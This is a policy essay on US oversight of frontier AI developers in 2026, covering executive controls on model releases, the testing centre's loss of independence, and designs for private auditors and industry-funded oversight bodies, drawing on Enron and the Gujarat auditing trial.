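The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. It says the government's treatment of Anthropic showed all other developers what might happen if they refused a request. The think tank, which is usually critical of Trump, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects mainly to the secrecy and to the lack of a law from Congress setting out when a president may hold back a model.

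It also calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the June order. That slightly overstates the conflict, because the disclaimer covers only the section of the order that sets up the voluntary framework, and Lutnick relied on export controls instead. Still, the disclaimer is now much less reassuring, because a company that declines the voluntary process can receive an order under a different law. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, discusses the legal questions raised by these "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan 2026).

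Nothing legally required OpenAI to wait for clearance, so this was not a full approval requirement, though in practice the difference was small. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have agreed so readily if Anthropic had not just lost two models.

The restrictions were at least short. The controls applied to Anthropic's models for 18 days, and GPT-5.6 waited 12 days for clearance, compared with the six to ten months that the FDA allows itself for a new drug. Officials could move quickly partly because they did not have to publish a standard, invite comments or answer objections. Those steps are slow, but companies learn from them what they have to do to get a model released.

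### The testing centre and the White House

The Commerce Department has a small centre that tests frontier models. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the autumn of 2026 and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

On 5 May the centre announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. Sources told CNN that the centre deleted the announcement a few days later at the request of the White House, which considered it inconsistent with the coming executive order. In June administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

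The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said that trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions.

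The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two anonymous former government officials. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

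The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It replied in a statement that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks.

Neither news report gives an example of an altered finding. The centre was never legally independent, since it belongs to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss at will. The end of public reports is more serious than the new reporting line, because outside researchers can no longer compare the centre's results with their own tests and notice if anything is missing.

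### Who should control the regulator

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the *Slaughter* ruling defeats every current proposal for a federal AI agency. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause AI development until a new cabinet agency is in place. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, wants an office that can block a model's release. The Treasury wants an industry body that reports to one of its own officials. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that each plan leaves final authority with an official whom the president can fire at will. He would rely on a private standards board instead.

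Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, has called for an independent commission. Congress can create one, but after *Slaughter* it probably could not protect the members from dismissal if they had power over companies. A commission would still be somewhat harder to control than a single official, because a president would have to dismiss several people in public and then get the Senate to confirm replacements.

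Many lawyers see presidential control as an improvement. Alessandra Caruso of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, complains that protected officials could make policy and prosecute people with "no meaningful check on their power" (Caruso 2026, in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*). Roberts argued that voters know whom to blame for a bad decision when the president is in charge, and that officials who escape the president's control often become more obedient to Congress. The history of the Minerals Management Service supports the second claim, since pressure from Congress to expand drilling probably did as much harm as any oil company.

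This argument strongly supports letting elected officials decide how much risk from AI the country should accept, but it is weaker support for letting them make decisions about a particular model. Voters choose a president every four years on dozens of issues, and few would change their vote because one company's model came out three weeks late. They also cannot blame a president for a decision they never hear about. For voters to check the regulator, as Roberts wants, the government has to publish its rules and decisions, which it has not done with the August framework.

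A once-independent agency has already followed the president on AI. Days after the *Slaughter* ruling, the FTC issued a policy statement that closely tracked Trump's AI agenda (Branch, 2026, *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*). The ruling may not have caused this, because Trump had removed the commission's Democrats more than a year earlier. Gibson Dunn expects policy to swing more from one president to the next, which would be awkward for developers who plan expensive training runs years ahead.

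### Safeguards that do not depend on job security

A president who can dismiss the head of an agency still cannot lawfully order the agency to break the law. Suppose a statute let an AI regulator block a model only if the developer had skipped a required test or the test had found a specified danger. A president could replace an official who refused to block a disfavoured company's model, but the replacement would still have to satisfy a court that one of these grounds existed. Anthropic's framework takes this approach, with four violations as the grounds.

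A law that limits the government's grounds for restricting an AI model achieves little if the government can use another law instead. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic in June without needing an AI statute. The Center for American Progress therefore wants any restriction on a model to be subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps an override by Congress, whatever legal authority the government uses. It would still let the executive branch restrict a dangerous model temporarily.

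Published criteria would let outsiders check whether the government treats similar models alike. Officials have good reason to keep some tests classified, because the details could help hackers, but they could still publish the capability level that triggers a restriction, the reasons for each decision, and the names of partners who get early access. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, but if the framework is unpublished, outsiders probably wouldn't find out.

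Deadlines prevent a government from blocking a model just by failing to decide. The 30 days in the June order apply only to the government's access before trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long the public must wait after that. A law could make every restriction lapse after, say, 60 days unless a judge extended it. But a harmful model could then go on sale because an official missed a date, which was also the danger with the old automatic approval of drugs.

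Courts can act fast enough to matter. Fifteen days after Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a judge ordered that she could keep her job. An equally quick ruling for Anthropic would have come three days before the Commerce Department lifted its controls. But Cook could point to a law that limited the president's reasons for dismissing her, whereas the June order expressly gives companies no enforceable rights. Judges are also usually reluctant to second-guess the government on national security. And a developer that needs the same officials to clear its next model in three months may decide not to sue them, even if it expects to win.

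Congress could reserve the power to override a restriction, but that power would be hard to use. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down laws that let Congress cancel executive decisions without the president's signature. An override would therefore have to be an ordinary law. The president who imposed the restriction could veto it, and overcoming the veto would take two-thirds of both houses. Making long restrictions expire unless Congress passed a law to renew them would be more effective, because inaction by Congress would then end a restriction instead of prolonging it.

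The president cannot dismiss state officials. Disclosure laws in California and New York would make some information public even if the federal government published nothing. These laws do not give either state the power to approve models before release. Governors can abuse power too, though no governor could control every state's rules.

State regulators' power also depends on the federal government not overriding state laws. In its policy statement, the FTC claimed that the federal law against unfair and deceptive practices could override some state AI laws, though it acknowledged that the law has no express provision for this. A court may well reject the claim. Congress could override the state laws itself. If it also created a federal regulator, the president would control the only agency left with power over frontier models.

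## Private auditors and industry-funded oversight bodies

A government can leave much of a safety regulator's work to private organisations. They can pay experts more than the civil service does and change a test without a rulemaking. The president cannot fire their staff, an advantage that has mattered more since *Trump v. Slaughter*. But in most designs, the industry they check pays for them.

### Three designs

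Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed licensed private regulators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide which outcomes are acceptable, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private companies would work out how to achieve them and apply for a licence, and every developer would have to hire a licensed company. These private regulators would compete for customers by making compliance cheaper or less intrusive. To stop them from competing by being lenient, the government would check results and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose customers missed the target.

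Judging private regulators by their results works best when failures are frequent enough to count. With thousands of self-driving cars on the road, a government can soon tell whether a regulator's clients crash too often. But suppose a lax AI auditor has five clients, each with a 3% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and a good auditor would have kept that chance to 1%. The lax auditor has a 63% chance of seeing no catastrophes in three years (0.97¹⁵), compared with 86% for the good one. The government would therefore have to judge AI auditors by their methods, which requires much of the expertise it had hoped to do without.

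A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules under government supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for American stockbrokers. A broker that deals with the public has to join, pay fees, follow FINRA's rules and admit its inspectors. FINRA can fine members, or put them out of business by expelling them. The SEC, the federal markets regulator, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

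FINRA's record is mixed. Its inspectors regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without discovering his Ponzi scheme, the largest known, which he ran from an advisory business outside FINRA's remit. Madoff had also sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor. But the SEC, a government agency, missed the fraud too, despite repeated tip-offs.

Gadinis prefers the accounting model, in which one body writes the standard and separate firms check whether companies follow it. In 1973 accountants' professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for 25 years the profession ran it. Then the SEC refused to recognise the committee's standards unless it changed. In 2001 a reform separated the people who wrote the standards from the industry that paid for them. Board members became full-time, cut ties with their firms, and drew salaries from a foundation they did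 not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has had a veto over who joins the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

| | Licensed private auditors | Self-regulatory organisation | Independent standards board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | The government sets the outcome, and auditors choose the methods | The organisation, with government approval | The board |
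| Who checks | An auditor the company chooses | The organisation's own inspectors | An auditor the company chooses |
| Who pays | Each company pays its auditor | All members pay fees | The industry funds the board, and each company pays its auditor |
| Who can punish | The government | The organisation, subject to appeal | The government |

Gadinis thinks AI companies already have most of what this model needs, including published safety frameworks and internal reviews, but lack a written standard and auditors to verify that they meet it. He notes that California has begun to register inspectors, but nobody has told them what standard to apply.

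### Why a paid auditor may keep quiet

Separating the standard-setters from their funders does not make the auditors independent. Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts in partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting expert, repeatedly objected to Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off the account after Enron complained.

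Enron's fees made up well under 1% of the worldwide revenue of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, so the firm had more to lose from a damaged reputation than from losing Enron as a client. But the account mattered far more to the partners who handled it than to the firm. Andersen lost its reputation and stopped auditing public companies in 2002. An AI auditor's concern for its reputation could likewise fail to protect the public if the staff who work with a developer every day stand to lose most from offending it.

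Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It made independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor, and banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also created a public board to inspect auditors, though companies still choose and pay their own.

Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest. They once sold their ratings to investors, but in the 1970s they began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83% of them. Banks could get favorable ratings without bribery by approaching several agencies and hiring the most generous. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to securities, but the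 final law required a study instead.

Suppose an AI auditor has five clients and makes a profit of $10 million a year from each. If it reports that one client's safeguards are inadequate, it loses that client. If it keeps quiet and the government finds out, it loses its licence and all $50 million. Keeping quiet is therefore more profitable on average if the chance of discovery is less than 20%. An auditor with only one client would lose the same $10 million whether it reported the problem or was caught hiding it, so keeping quiet would be more profitable unless discovery was certain. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, many AI auditors would have very few clients.

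### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, where polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

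The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a reformed system, and the others went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

- Plants no longer chose their auditors, who were allocated at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly.
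- Engineers from independent colleges returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these rechecks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but rechecks found that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

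Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly on the plants that had not hired them. The improvement therefore came from giving auditors better incentives rather than from using better auditors.

Plants under the reformed system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. This modest reduction came mainly from the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violations. They might have ignored the report if the government had not been willing to punish them.

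Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. The result is also hard to apply to AI, because competent evaluators can disagree in good faith about whether a model is dangerous, while engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar readings. Rechecks would work best for specific claims, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Random assignment also requires several capable auditors, each of whom would need time to learn a developer's systems. A term of two or three years might be a sensible compromise.

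### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The draft would have made large developers hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" every six months, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Commerce Department's testing centre would have licensed these organisations, and its annual budget would have risen tenfold to $100 million. Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC* that the draft relied on private audits and gave no federal agency the power to block a model's release.

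The trade group NetChoice complained that the audits could expose trade secrets. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen worried instead that the law would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The most controversial part was a three-year ban on state laws about how companies develop AI models.

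The legislation is still a draft, but its sponsors turned the part about frontier models into a separate bill and introduced it on 23 July, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require more outside checking of larger developers.

| Developer | Threshold | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
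| Frontier | Has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | None |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Licensed verifier, which also judges whether the safeguards are good enough and reports at least every six months |

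A developer can pass an annual audit by following a weak framework. The bill limits this problem by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks.

The system for very large developers is close to Hadfield and Clark's. An organisation that wants a licence proposes its own tests and methods, and the department decides whether they are adequate. The verifier has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is an odd question for an auditor, since it requires deciding how much risk the public should accept. A verifier that wants to please its client can also do so easily by being optimistic about the benefits.

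The bill is weaker than the Gujarat reform on how auditors are chosen and paid. Developers would still choose their verifiers, and the bill sets up no central fund to pay them. A large developer could not make its annual auditor's fee depend on the result, but the auditor could still be lenient in the hope of winning next year's contract. The bill is stronger on rechecks. The department could order a further assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings. Verifiers would also have to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for a developer to hide unfavorable findings.

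A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But it would be immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, because no auditor could pay for a $200 billion accident and few would take the work if they had to. A cap on damages would have kept more of the incentive to be careful.

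A private verifier that found a model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only with a new finding.

The bill has not become law. In late August one of its sponsors was still pressing for a committee session in September to amend and vote on it (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). As of 17 September the full House had not taken up any of the 11 AI bills its committees approved over the summer (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, this one will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

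### OpenAI's blueprint and the FINRA-style plans

OpenAI's blueprint, a policy paper from June 2026, would combine private audits with government testing. Large developers would hire an outside auditor every year, and the Commerce Department's centre would certify organisations to do further technical assessments. The centre itself would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not block a model. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded.

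If the centre missed its deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would protect companies from queues, but Congress could then weaken the whole system just by underfunding the centre, though OpenAI says Congress should provide the money and staff before it makes testing compulsory.

In July, Demis Hassabis published a plan for a body modelled on FINRA, Claims Journal reported. The industry would fund it, the federal government would oversee it, and a board of independent technical experts would review models. The body would work with government laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised the plan, which is still a proposal.

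Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan inside the administration. In July, the White House was reviewing a version in which the new body would report to the SEC, and officials had not decided how to fund it or what it would test. By September, Gadinis was describing a body that would report to a Treasury official. The voluntary agreement that the White House signed with AI companies that month did not include such a body.

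A FINRA-style body would avoid the worst problem with private auditors, because a developer could not replace an inspector it disliked. Compulsory fees would also prevent a company from threatening to withdraw funding. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, most of them too small to influence it alone, whereas an AI body might depend on five or six companies for its money and most of its experts. These companies could also use the body against newcomers by favouring tests that suit their own models. Hassabis's independent board would help, provided the companies did not appoint its members.

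Such a body would also be subject to the president's control. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private organisation may not have the final say over the use of government power. Any AI body that could punish developers would probably need a government official overseeing it, and the president could dismiss that official. Gadinis's board would be less exposed to that control because it would only write standards.

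### Illinois and the White House Accord

Illinois has gone further than Congress with a law, signed in July 2026, that will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, no other state had required this before. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the law has no system for licensing the auditors. The FRONTIER Act would override the Illinois law, and if Congress passed the bill soon, the audits might never take place.

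The earliest audits may come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Each company promised internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor, and a committee of independent directors to receive the reports. The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

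The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They will therefore hire the auditors a month before they have to settle what the auditors will check. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

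Under the Accord, each company writes its own standard and chooses and pays its own auditor, and nobody can punish it for failing. The Accord is weaker in these respects than the system Enron was under, because Enron had to follow accounting rules it had not written. The committee of directors is a safeguard, since it gives the auditor somebody other than the managers to report to. The audits could also be useful practice for a profession that barely exists. But even an honest auditor's warning would have no effect unless the company chose to act on it or publish it.

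### Speed, capture and the government's share

Private bodies would not be much faster than an agency at the start. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, through the same rulemaking procedure that took just over four years on average in the GAO's sample. Very large developers would have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. Even if officials met every deadline, mandatory verification might not begin until 18 months after the bill became law.

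Later changes should be quicker, at least for the details, because a verifier could try a new test on next month's model and others could copy it if it worked. Writing a single standard for everyone is slower, even without a government procedure. The International Accounting Standards Board and its predecessor worked from 1997 to 2017 on a full standard for insurance contracts. AI companies would do better with a short permanent standard and tests that auditors can change.

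Private auditors can be harder or easier to capture than a public agency, depending on who is trying to influence them. A president or an industry can pressure a single agency more easily than it can pressure several competing auditors. But an individual developer has more leverage over an auditor than over an agency, because it can hire a different auditor. An outside auditor is still better than the arrangement at Boeing, whose own employees approved parts of its aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

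Independence from funders also does not protect a standards board from politicians. In 1993 the American accounting standards board proposed that companies count managers' stock options as an expense, which would have lowered reported profits. Companies lobbied fiercely against the proposal, and in 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 to condemn it. The board gave way and did not impose the rule until 2004, after Enron's collapse had changed the politics. Frontier developers could appeal to Congress in the same way if a private board wrote a standard they disliked.

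The government has to do some of the work itself, whichever design it chooses. Only a legislature can require audits of companies that do not want them, and elected officials should decide how much risk the public has to accept. Officials also hold the classified information needed to test for some weapons risks, and a private auditor cannot order a company to switch off its model.

The Gujarat trial suggests that the government should also assign the auditors and pay them from a compulsory charge on developers. Congress could add this to the FRONTIER Act without changing who does the audits. It would add little to developers' costs, since they would have to pay for the audits anyway. Rechecking would need public experts, but if the Commerce Department's centre repeated one in five of the auditors' tests, it would need roughly a fifth as many staff as an agency that did all the testing itself.
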